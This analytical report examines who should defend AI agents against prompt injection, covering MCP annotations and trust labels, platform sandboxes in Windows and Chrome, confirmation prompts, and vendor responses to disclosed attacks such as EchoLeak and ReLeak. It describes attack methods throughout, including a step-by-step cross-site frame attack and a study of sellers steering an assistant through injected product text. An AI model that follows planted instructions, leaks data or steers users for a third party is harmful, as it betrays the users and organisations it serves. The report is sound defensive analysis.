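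Cursor's models may also have contributed to its four failures. The researchers ran Cursor on several models with its default settings and Langflow on an older Claude model, so their data don't fully support the claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Some results also depend on the set-up. Two applications stopped the link attack only because they run in a text terminal, where they can't create clickable links. Cursor and Cline ran the script only when explicitly told to. The paper gives one outcome for each pairing, and the versions tested are now a year old.

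Static validation would probably help less than the table suggests. Cursor and Cline refused to download a script from "attacker.com" but accepted addresses that looked less suspicious, and an attacker can reword a description as easily as change an address.

A host can follow the specification's advice to show a tool's inputs to the user and still leave stolen credentials out of view. Claude Desktop's approval dialog included every argument, but the user had to scroll sideways to see long ones in full.

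### Why a server's own label proves nothing

MCP lets a server's operator describe how risky each tool is. These *annotations* include four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with anything outside a closed system. If the operator leaves out a hint, the default is the riskier answer.

A client mostly uses the hints to decide whether to ask the user before a call. An operator who wants to delete the user's files can mark the deleting tool as read-only, and a client that relies on the mark won't ask. The client can't tell from the mark that it is false, because an honest operator would mark a harmless tool the same way. While the maintainers were reviewing the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable".

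The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Such a client would therefore trust the annotations on the stranger's translation server, once installed, as much as those on the retailer's own database.

A hint that calls for more caution is safer to believe than one that calls for less. If an unknown operator falsely marks a tool as destructive, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question. A host can therefore tighten a check in response to anyone's hint, but should loosen one only if it has independent reasons to trust the operator.

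We can trust the operator without knowing whether to trust a ticket. An honest ticketing company may correctly mark its tool as open to the outside world, but that mark covers everything the tool returns, including notes that the retailer's own staff added to the ticket.

### What a protocol could carry

Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, that would label a tool's results instead of the tool itself. In November 2025, its first draft had labels for sensitive, private, outside and malicious content and a field for attribution, according to the discussion thread for *SEP-1862*, a related Model Context Protocol proposal. Each item in a result could have its own labels, so a stranger's complaint and a staff note could be told apart even if they arrived together.

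These labels help only if they survive from call to call. After the support agent has read the hostile ticket and looked up customer records, it writes an email, which is new text with no label of its own. Any word of that email may depend on anything the model has read, so the cautious rule is that an output inherits every label in the sequence. If the model has read the texts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on a text *x*, then its output *y* gets

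*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ *L*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ).

The ticket is labelled "outside" and the records "private", so the email has both labels, and the host can hold any outgoing message with both. The draft has such a rule, which makes sensitivity marks persist across an agent's sessions. It would also let the host attach labels to its requests, so the mail server could itself refuse a private message without having seen the ticket.

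Under this rule, labels are added but never removed. After the first ticket or two, everything the agent writes is labeled both outside and private, so the worker has to approve every email. The developer can avoid much of this by starting a new session for each ticket or by tracking individual values, as CaMeL does.

A protocol could also protect tool descriptions from tampering. With *pinning*, the host stores a fingerprint of each description when someone approves it, and requires new approval if the description changes. This would catch an operator who runs a translation server honestly for a month and then adds hidden instructions to its description. But honest operators also update their descriptions, and each update would require another approval.

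A digital signature shows who published a tool description and that nobody has altered it since. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a layer around MCP with signed tool definitions and messages, but it is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

Signing a tool description or pinning it to a fixed version does not show that it is harmless, because an unknown publisher can sign a poisoned description and a company can pin one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity checks and the failure to separate input from instructions as distinct threats.

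### How far the proposals have got

According to MCP's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, a change to the protocol begins as a draft with a sponsor, goes through informal and then formal review, and becomes final once a reference implementation is complete. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the GitHub and OpenAI proposal as a draft. The proposal was not on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals as of 28 November 2026.

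In April 2026, the charter created an interest group for annotations, led by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI. The group can recommend changes but not make them, and the charter leaves open whether tool results should have annotations.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, plans the next release for 30 March 2027. Its priorities include agents' identities, message transport and the format of tool results, but not trust labels. Proposals outside the priorities can still be accepted, but they face "a longer queue and a higher bar for justification". Review for the March release closes in mid-January, so trust labels will probably not be included.

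MCP already lets servers add optional labels for content's intended audience and priority, but according to the roadmap, most implementers haven't adopted them and the maintainers may drop them. Trust labels could easily go largely unused too, because operators gain little by labelling content until hosts act on the labels, and host builders gain little by supporting labels that few operators send.

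A retailer that runs both its own host and its own ticketing server can already try out custom labels in MCP's custom metadata field, though other companies' hosts would ignore them.

### An operator with something to sell

An operator may itself want to influence the agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied businesses that inject instructions through text about their own products. In the experiment, GPT-5 assisted simulated users choosing among three options, in tasks such as travel or software. The provider of one option could write only the text attached to its option. It couldn't see the user's data, change the assistant's permissions or alter the facts about any option.

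In its text, the provider told the assistant to keep the provider's option in focus, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The provider knew nothing about the user, but the assistant had legitimate access to the user's notes or memory and could supply the personal reasons itself.

| Test environment | Users who authorised the provider's option, neutral text | Users who authorised it, injected text |
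|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Each figure is an average over six models that played the user, with 144 trials per model. The personal connection mattered most. In one PARE comparison, telling the assistant only to focus on the option led to authorisation in 43.8% of trials. Adding an instruction to connect the option to the user raised the rate to 79.9%, while adding the offer of help instead lowered it to 34.0%.

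Real people may be harder to steer than simulated ones. The provider's option also always met the user's core requirements, and when the researchers replayed proposals with the wrong configuration, the simulated users rejected all of them, so the results apply to steering between plausible choices. Wang and colleagues didn't study MCP operators specifically, but a hotel or shop that runs an MCP server for its own catalogue is in the same position as the provider in their study.

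Many of the protections in MCP's specification would miss this. The provider has not lied about its product, so a fact check would find nothing wrong. The label "supplied by the operator" would be accurate. The user has approved the purchase, but on the advice of an assistant that was following the seller's instructions.

An operator with a stake in the outcome can't be the sole judge of how far to trust its own content. It can state where the content came from, but the host or the organisation that deploys the agent has to decide what content from that source may influence. The same limit applies to website operators in SPIDES, a browser defence in which they mark parts of their own pages as trusted.

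### Stewards, registries and operators

MCP's Core Maintainers set the protocol's direction together with its working groups (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The New MCP Roadmap*). They could define a shared set of labels, write the rule for passing them on, and state the host's duty to get consent in the capitalized keywords that mark formal requirements. They have already adopted one client security proposal, which covers installing servers on a user's own machine. They also now require conformance tests before a change to the standard becomes final, so they could test whether a host drops a label between calls.

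The protocol stewards' software may matter more than the wording of their specification. They publish development kits, ready-made code for building clients and servers, and the main kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. If the kits passed labels on by default, hosts built with them would too, even if their builders never read the specification. In cloud computing, defaults of this kind protected far more customers than advice did.

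But the stewards never see a tool call, and they can't stop a host from ignoring a label. Many of the people who shape the rules work for companies that would have to follow them. Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic all have staff in the annotations group and build both hosts and servers. These companies know what is practical, but they have reasons to prefer a recommendation (SHOULD) to a requirement (MUST). Outside pressure may help. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes gaps that need closing before anyone relies on MCP in security-critical settings.

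Registries are directories where people find servers. The Model Context Protocol project runs an official one and has a procedure for authenticating publishers. A registry can also scan descriptions, store a fingerprint of each version and remove a server after a complaint. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source servers in which 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, so there are problems to find. But a registry checks a server before anyone uses it, so it would approve the retailer's ticketing server and could not detect the hostile ticket, which arrives later. Users can also connect to a server that no registry lists.

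Tool operators can do the most about data they hold. The ticketing company built the public form, so it can label the text that came from it. It can also publish the exact format of its results. MCP makes this optional, but requires a server to follow any format it declares. Developers using CaMeL need that format, and it would also keep the stranger's words in a known field.

Operators also control access. MCP lets a server offer different tools depending on the caller's credentials, so the ticketing company could issue a credential that only allows reading tickets, and the mail company could issue one that only allows sending to addresses the retailer has approved. The retailer would still have to choose the narrower credential, and its agent platform would have to support it.

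## What can agent platforms, browsers and operating systems enforce for everyone?

The support agent's model can only produce a text request to send the stolen records. Other software has to carry out that request, and it can block it no matter what the ticket led the model to output. The company that builds this software can therefore protect every agent that runs on it, including agents whose developers have never heard of prompt injection.

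Surapani and colleagues propose deciding whether an agent may call a tool when it tries to do so. They apply an old security principle called complete mediation, which means checking every access as it happens instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. The check should consider both whose authority the agent is using and where the content behind the action came from. Unlike the mail service, the software that assembled the model's input sequence has both the worker's instruction and the ticket.

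Different companies run that software, depending on how the agent acts. If the support agent calls the mail service directly, the agent platform makes the call and the worker's browser only displays the result. If the agent instead clicks through a webmail page in the worker's browser, the browser can stop the click. An agent that opens files or runs commands on the worker's computer goes through the operating system. A rule for browsers alone would miss many agents, including the support agent when it calls the mail service directly.

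### Sandboxes and credentials

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. Docker, which makes tools for running software in isolation, offers one for agents. The agent gets its own virtual machine, where it can install and run any software. A proxy on the host computer handles the agent's outside connections and blocks them by default.

The proxy also holds the agent's API keys, the secrets that identify a customer to an online service, and adds them to outgoing requests. The keys never enter the virtual machine, so no planted instruction can make the agent reveal one. But if a hostile document leads the agent to send a harmful request to an approved service, the proxy still adds the key.

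For the retailer, network rules like these would stop the agent from uploading the customer table to a stranger's server, but not from emailing the records through the approved mail service. The rules also apply to each call separately. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds", limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls, as one of the main unsolved problems. An agent platform could at least count customer lookups, since one per ticket is normal but ten thousand would copy the whole table.

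The Frontier Model Forum describes a more drastic restriction that some developers offer, a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. A hostile page then has little private data to steal and no account to misuse. This mode suits tasks like comparing prices, but not answering support tickets, because the agent would need to sign in.

### Windows and the agent's own account

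Programs on a personal computer traditionally run with the permissions of the person who started them, so an agent could open any file its user could. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an alternative called the agent workspace. The agent gets its own Windows account and works in a separate session, as a second user would. Windows can then set permissions for the agent alone and distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in its logs.

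The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. Agents can then request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads. In early previews, turning the workspace on gave agents access to all six, but since December 2025 Windows has asked the user first by default. For each agent, the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time or refuse access.

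In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to defend the boundaries that the agent workspace relies on, under its usual criteria for security fixes. But Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can still override an agent's instructions. For example, an agent with access to the Documents folder can read a hostile file there and then alter the other files.

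Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a second system in June, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), for other companies' agents. A developer declares what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs. The lighter version runs model-written code in a process with restricted file and network access. A heavier version gives the agent its own account and isolates it from the user's desktop and clipboard. GitHub's command-line coding agent and OpenClaw already use MXC.

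The June preview of MXC had serious gaps. *At Build 2026 Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS for AI* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) reported a warning in Microsoft's code repository for the project that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. The repository also listed filtering by network address as not yet supported on Windows. Microsoft made MXC generally available in October, but the policies that would let employers manage it through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were still due "soon" (Millward, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, 2026). Until they arrive, the limits depend mostly on what each developer declares.

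Both systems limit what an agent can damage. These limits don't depend on what the agent has read, so they stay the same after it opens a hostile file.

### Chrome and the sites an agent may use

Browsers track which website content comes from. Under the *same-origin policy*, a page from one site can't read or alter a page from another, so a malicious site in one tab can't read a bank account page open in another. But an agent that reads and acts on both pages can carry data between them.

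Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested this on seven browser agents in January and February 2026. Their attack goes as follows:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which embeds a frame showing a page from another site, such as a bank.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to include the contents of the frame and type the summary into a form.
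4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the data.

The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in its agent mode. In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, the agent had enough access for the attack, so only the model's resistance to the hidden text could prevent it. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had less access and could do less for their users. The attack also requires the bank to let other sites embed its pages and to keep the user signed in on those embedded pages. But a malicious advertisement can also use the attack in reverse, to steal from the page that embeds it.

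Two months earlier, Google had published a design to prevent this kind of theft. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which sites are relevant to each task. Some of these sites are read-only for the agent, while on others it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other site, so in the attack above the model would never see the bank's page. The gating function doesn't read web content, so hostile pages can't give it instructions.

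Chrome's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act. Google wanted to see how this worked on real tasks before adding the limits on reading. The absence of those limits may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found the conditions for the attack in Chrome.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with what the user asked for and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but not the web page. Chrome also lets the agent visit a web address written by the model only if the address is known and public. Otherwise, an attacker could make the agent leak private data by visiting an address that contains it. Ordinary code enforces this rule, which suits almost every user because few people need an agent to invent addresses.

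Finally, Chrome's agent must ask the user before visiting any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. However, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, because Chrome relies partly on models to recognise when the agent is about to do so.

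Suppose the support agent worked through Chrome. It could act on the ticketing system, the customer database and the webmail page, because all three would be relevant to the task. Site limits can't separate a stranger's ticket from a colleague's note when both come from the ticketing site. The critic would compare a proposed email with the worker's request to answer the queue, and might well find that they match. A confirmation would then be the only remaining safeguard.

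Parker calls prompt injection an "open challenge", and Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach of the agent's boundaries.

### Other companies' agents in the browser

Companies other than Google also supply agents for Chrome, as extensions. Engineers at Microsoft and Google are drafting WebMCP, an interface through which a website can offer tools to any agent in the browser. A shop could provide a "check order" tool, for example, so that the agent doesn't have to search the page for the right button. *WebMCP*, a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, is not a standard of the W3C, the web standards body, and is not on track to become one.

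Google (2026) advises websites to use three labels for these tools. One marks tools that return text from users or other outsiders, another marks tools that take actions such as transferring money, and the third marks tools that change nothing. The ticketing site could put the first label on the tool that fetches tickets. But an attacker's site also writes its own labels, so these labels have the same weakness as MCP's annotations.

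Google (2026) separately advises developers of agents that use WebMCP to restrict the agent to relevant sites, assume that a tool changes something unless its label or description clearly indicates otherwise, and ask the user to confirm actions. Google built similar measures into Chrome's own agent but only recommends them for extensions. It says it may revise the policies of the Chrome Web Store, where people get extensions, to reflect what it learns about agents. That could make these measures mandatory for extensions in the store.

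According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the architecture and privacy reviewers of WebMCP had not yet responded when the group met in August, and the threat model was still a draft.

| System | Default | Who can change it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's own agent | Critic, limits on where it can act, page scanning and confirmations | Users can share more pages with the agent; employers can add data rules | Prompt injection itself; limits on reading were not in the first version |
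| Windows agent workspace | Off; once on, asks before opening personal folders | Administrators turn it on; users set folder access for each agent | Injection within the permitted folders; stricter account rules planned |
| MXC | Applies to agents whose developers adopt it | Developers declare the limits; employers' Intune policies to follow | Stronger isolation in small virtual machines planned in June |
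| WebMCP | Other websites can't see a site's tools | Sites choose the labels and which other sites may use their tools | Consent across several parties; security review |

### How much is a confirmation worth?

A person's approval counts as a check under the separation requirement if they can see what they are approving. A platform can build the approval request from the tool call, showing the actual recipient and the attached records. If the model writes the request, the hostile ticket can influence the wording.

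The number of approval requests also matters. The SPIDES tests averaged 1.84 per task. At that rate, a queue of forty tickets would produce about 74 requests, nearly all for harmless actions, and a support worker near the end of the queue might well approve a harmful action.

The Frontier Model Forum worries that users will ignore confirmations or click through them, creating "the illusion of oversight". It offers no measurements, so we don't know how quickly attention fades. But even a fairly careless worker reduces the risk somewhat. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile ticket gets the model to request the email, and *q* the chance that the worker approves it. The attack then succeeds with probability *pq*. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tickets is

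1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%,

compared with 63% without the worker. If the worker approves only one hostile request in ten, it falls to about 9.5%.

Asking less often would probably lower *q*, so platforms should save questions for actions that fixed rules can't settle. For example, an agent might not need approval to reply to the address on a customer's order, but it would need approval to send an email containing another customer's details. Chrome sometimes asks users to complete the final step of a purchase themselves, which probably takes more attention than pressing "yes". A Windows user who is tired of questions can choose "Allow Always", but this also removes the check.

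Confirmations become less effective as agents take on more work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that when several agents run in parallel and influence one another, nobody can practically review each output.

### Should the duty fall on platforms?

There are far fewer platforms than tools or applications. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could examine seven browser agents by hand, whereas Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A regulator could inspect the major browsers and operating systems, and each fix would reach many users. Chrome, for example, updates automatically. Cloud customers were slow to turn on protections, so those that platforms turn on by default should protect many people who would never have chosen them.

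Competition gives platforms a reason to wait for a common rule, just as it does application developers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the most restrictive browsers give the agent only limited information about a page, which severely reduces the agent's usefulness.

However, a platform's maker doesn't know what is sensitive to a particular business. Google can put banks on Chrome's list because nearly everyone considers them sensitive, but it can't recognise one retailer's customer table. The usual answer is for the platform to enforce rules that the business writes. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes how Google does this in Chrome Enterprise Premium, its browser product for organisations, where an employer's rules against moving confidential data apply to agents as they do to staff. At a February meeting of the WebMCP group (minutes in W3C, 2026), one participant imagined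 that finance and health companies would have stricter requirements for agents, and another asked whether a browser policy set by the employer could meet them.

Google's Chrome stops an employee's agent from opening or exporting data that the employee isn't allowed to open or export. That wouldn't help against the hostile ticket, because the support worker is allowed to open every customer's record. Employers would have to write rules that give the agent narrower permissions than the worker, at least while it is handling a stranger's text. A small retailer may not have anyone who can write such rules, so the platform would need a reasonable default, such as holding any message to a new address after the agent has read outside content.

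That default would interrupt some legitimate work. Google simplified its site limits partly to avoid this, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that withdrawing permissions after each task is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. But organisations can loosen a strict default later, or only for some users. Microsoft lets administrators choose looser policies for particular groups, such as developers' machines, so most employees can keep the stricter ones. Loosening a rule is also a decision that the organisation can later explain.

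The worry that platforms will favour their own agents is harder to answer. Google makes Chrome and the Gemini agent inside it, and also sets the rules of the extension store. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users about Claude for Chrome, a rival agent from Anthropic, because it is an extension that can insert its own code into web pages. Google would have a sound security reason to restrict what such extensions may do, but doing so would also weaken a competitor. Outsiders would struggle to tell which motive mattered more.

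Platforms can reduce this suspicion by opening their controls to rivals. Microsoft publishes MXC's code and names OpenAI, Nvidia and Manus among its partners, although the first agent it described as using the Windows workspace was its own Copilot. The WebMCP draft's term "browser's agent" covers agents in extensions as well as built-in ones. But the draft's editors come from Microsoft and Google, and in August its architecture review entry was still labelled "Missing: Multi-stakeholder support".

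A regulator could go further by requiring a result instead of a particular design. Any agent in the browser, including the browser maker's own, would have to show in tests that outside content can't trigger a privileged action without a check. Anthropic could meet the rule in its extension without adopting Google's critic or site lists. An independent body would have to run the tests, because a browser maker that judged its competitors' agents would still be a gatekeeper.

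## Who has made the fix when an attack was reported?

A researcher who finds a way to hijack an agent usually tells the company privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. The company can change its product or reply that someone else is responsible for the problem. If it accepts the report, the flaw often gets a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue that names the affected product and its maker. Companies' responses to these reports are better evidence of how they divide responsibility than the tables they publish, because accepting a report commits a company to some work.

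### Microsoft 365 Copilot, twice

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving emails, chats and files. Anyone who can email the employee can therefore put text where Copilot may find it. In January 2025 a research team called Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the team published the attack under the name EchoLeak on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

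The entry for CVE-2025-32711 in the vulnerability database GCVE names Microsoft as the vendor and Microsoft 365 Copilot as the product. It lists no version number, presumably because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers don't choose a version. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything.

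Cato Networks bought the team's company in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the team reported three more attacks on the same product, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each again began with an unread email, which Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question. The data left through an image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched, a link in a document that Copilot wrote, or the sandbox where Copilot runs code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the sandbox let outgoing traffic through, although Microsoft had documented that it was blocked.

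*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes attacks that Cato reported between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, 28 to 50 days after the reports. It fixed the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, 83 to 109 days after the reports. Each flaw has its own CVE, and customers again had nothing to install. Cato knows of no real attack that used these flaws.

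Microsoft took responsibility for the whole problem both times, but Cato's team still concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year between. Microsoft's filters against injected instructions had stopped none of the three attacks. Ben Naim (2026) had noticed the same pattern in August, when he compared four earlier disclosures in *Indirect Prompt Injection Examples*. He found that three vendors had closed three different exits "and left the same entry open". He works for a company that sells security software, so he has an interest in saying that vendors' patches are not enough, but Cato's findings support his conclusion.

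It is much easier to block the routes by which data leaves than the one by which an attack enters. A rule can specify exactly which addresses an image may come from, but a mailbox has to accept email from strangers. Blocking a route out does meet the separation requirement for one privileged action, since something other than the model now decides. Copilot needs such a check on every route out, and each new feature may add another route.

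In March 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the result, so that it would also affect the next document made from that report. Constantin (2026) writes in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that Microsoft made two fixes, neither of which closed the underlying flaw. Måløy published the technique on 28 July but withheld the exact wording.

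### GitHub's server

Some attacks are not the fault of any single product. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack on a user of GitHub, where programmers store code in private or public repositories. The user connects Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to GitHub's official MCP server. A stranger files an issue (a public bug report) on one of the user's public repositories. When the user asks the agent to look through the open issues, the stranger's text leads it to read the private repositories and publish what it finds. In the demonstration, the agent disclosed the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

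Invariant Labs first calls the attack a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, but later says that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub alone can't fix the problem. The later description is more accurate. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug in the server, which gave the agent the access its user's account allowed. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow". The model, Claude 4 Opus, was new and had extensive safety training, but it still followed the planted text.

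The researchers proposed a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. Ordinary code can enforce the rule by comparing the repository names in successive calls, but it has to run somewhere with access to the whole session, such as the host or a proxy in front of the server. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces the rule this way. The rule would block legitimate work that spans two repositories.

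Nobody issued a CVE for the attack. A CVE entry has to name a product, and each product here had worked as its maker intended. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, from a small security project, reports finding no vendor response. Someone reproduced the attack in a public issue in August 2025, and that issue went stale without an official reply. GitHub or Anthropic may have made changes without replying publicly, and Invariant Labs doesn't mention having warned either company before it published.

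### Anthropic and the calendar invitation

On 9 February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX reported that a calendar invitation could lead Claude to run a stranger's commands on the user's computer. The user had installed two kinds of Claude Desktop Extension, one that read the calendar and one that ran commands. These extensions are MCP servers packaged for easy installation from Anthropic's marketplace. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude followed the instructions in the invitation. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 users, and rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

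LayerX reports in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that Anthropic decided not to fix the flaw "at this time". Anthropic told Infosecurity Magazine, in *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, that the attack "falls outside our current threat model" because these extensions are local development tools that users choose, configure and grant permissions to. In LayerX's scenario, the user must also have allowed the tools to run without prompts. Anthropic advises people to be as careful with MCP servers as with any third-party software.

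This defence is reasonable as far as the confirmation prompts go. They are a check outside the model, and a user who turns them off removes the barrier that Anthropic supplied. Some people also want an assistant that can both read their calendar and run code, and a ban on that combination would prevent them from having one.

The comparison with third-party software is weaker. People who install software carefully are trying to avoid malicious programs, but neither extension in the attack had to be malicious. The danger came from having both installed at once, which a user has little chance of noticing while approving them one by one. The extensions also ran with all of the user's privileges and no sandbox, unlike Chrome extensions, and users didn't choose that.

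CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't dispute the facts. The disagreement was over whether vendors should ship products locked down or customers' security chiefs should change the settings. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, complained that AI companies "don't see themselves responsible" for their users' security, and called for a shared-responsibility model. CoSAI published one three months later, but it gives agent platforms conflicting duties, so it isn't clear that it would have settled this case.

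### A default in the MCP kits

The security company OX made a different complaint about Anthropic in 2026. An MCP host often starts a local server by running a command on the user's machine. Tom's Hardware explains that the official development kits pass this command on without sanitizing it, so a product that lets outsiders influence the command may run whatever they put in it. The dispute is more about a default in the kits than about separating content from actions, but it raises the same question of who should make the fix.

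OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces more than ten serious CVEs in products built with the kits to this one cause, including CVE-2026-30615 in the code editor Windsurf. OX also ran commands on six live commercial platforms. It wanted the protocol changed, but Anthropic declined. By OX's account, Anthropic said that the behaviour was intended, the default was secure, and developers were responsible for cleaning the input.

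Anthropic has a point, because this part of the kit is meant to start programs, and the developer, unlike the kit, can tell whether a command came from the product's own settings or from a stranger. But OX found the problem in more than 200 open-source projects, and the cloud companies' experience suggests that many of those developers won't act on a warning. The kits could at least refuse any command the developer hasn't listed. Anthropic was no longer the only party that could decide this, since it had given MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025.

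### Vulnerability, known limitation or user error

Vendors have no common rule for classifying these reports. Microsoft treats a leak from Copilot as a vulnerability. For agents on Windows, it promises to repair the boundaries around the agent, and Google's bounty for Chrome's agent has a similar scope. Under these policies, a model following planted text is a known limitation unless the text gets past a boundary, which makes it a vulnerability. Anthropic's reply to LayerX comes closer to treating the reported attack as user error.

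Paying for reports of breached boundaries makes sense, because a vendor can repair a boundary but can't fully repair a model. But it also gives vendors an incentive to promise fewer boundaries, since they will then have fewer vulnerabilities to fix. Claude's extensions, for example, had no sandbox, so the calendar invitation attack didn't breach one.

Severity scores are also inconclusive, because organizations can score the same flaw differently. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and takes account of whether the victim has to do anything. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, in which one click on a link let an attacker take emails and files through Copilot. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft scored it 6.5 because of the click, while the US National Vulnerability Database decided that no user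 interaction was needed and gave it 7.5. Varonis called the flaw critical and reported on the Cloud Security Alliance site that Microsoft had too. Microsoft publishes a verbal rating alongside the number, so it can call a flaw critical even if it scores it 6.5.

The question about user interaction is poorly suited to agents. LayerX and Cato both call their attacks "zero-click", yet in both the user has to ask the assistant for something. Needing that request offers little protection, because it is ordinary and the user can't see the danger in it. Scorers can still defend either answer, and the answer affects how quickly a vendor acts.

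Some researchers doubt that this procedure suits the problem. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking one prompt achieves little, because another will turn up, "often the same day", and that calling the problem "fixed" gives defenders a false sense of security. This criticism holds for fixes that block particular wordings, but it is too harsh on fixes that cut off an agent's ways of sending data out, because a sandbox with no network access prevents that however the attacker phrases the email.

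### Does it help when one company runs everything?

| Case | Who ran the parts | Vendor's answer | Time from report to fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft | Accepted | About four months | One, for Copilot |
| GitHub's MCP server, 2025 | GitHub, Anthropic and the user | None that Herkos could find | No fix reported | None |
| Claude Desktop Extensions, 2026 | Anthropic, the extensions' authors and the user | Declined | No fix when published | None reported |
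| MCP development kits, 2026 | The protocol's stewards and many product makers | Anthropic declined | Left to each product | More than ten, for products using the kits |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Microsoft | Accepted | 28 to 109 days | Three, for Copilot |

In these five cases, the company that ran the whole chain made the fix, and reports stalled or moved downstream when several parties were involved. Microsoft ran every part of Copilot's chain, even if it didn't train every model in it. Two more Copilot reports fit this pattern. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in August 2026 the company also repaired, on its own servers, another chain of flaws that Varonis had found.

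The sample is tiny, though, and not random. In the table, only Microsoft accepted reports and only Anthropic is recorded as refusing them, so the pattern may reflect two companies' policies. It may also reflect the difference between a hosted service, which Microsoft can change quickly, and software on people's own computers, where a stricter default breaks existing set-ups. Security companies with something to sell published all five cases, and they naturally choose striking ones. Flaws that vendors fixed quietly are missing. Kelly, writing for another such company, Waxell, complains that makers of agents have patched their own tools without telling customers.

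Companies that control every part of a product don't always fix reported attacks, either. The attack in Måløy's Word document still worked after 144 days in a product that Microsoft controlled entirely. In August 2026, the security company Security Arsenal wrote that attacks on AI browsers remained unpatched after the firm Zenity had reported them to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI makes both the browser and the model in ChatGPT Atlas, so it was unlikely to be waiting for another company to act.

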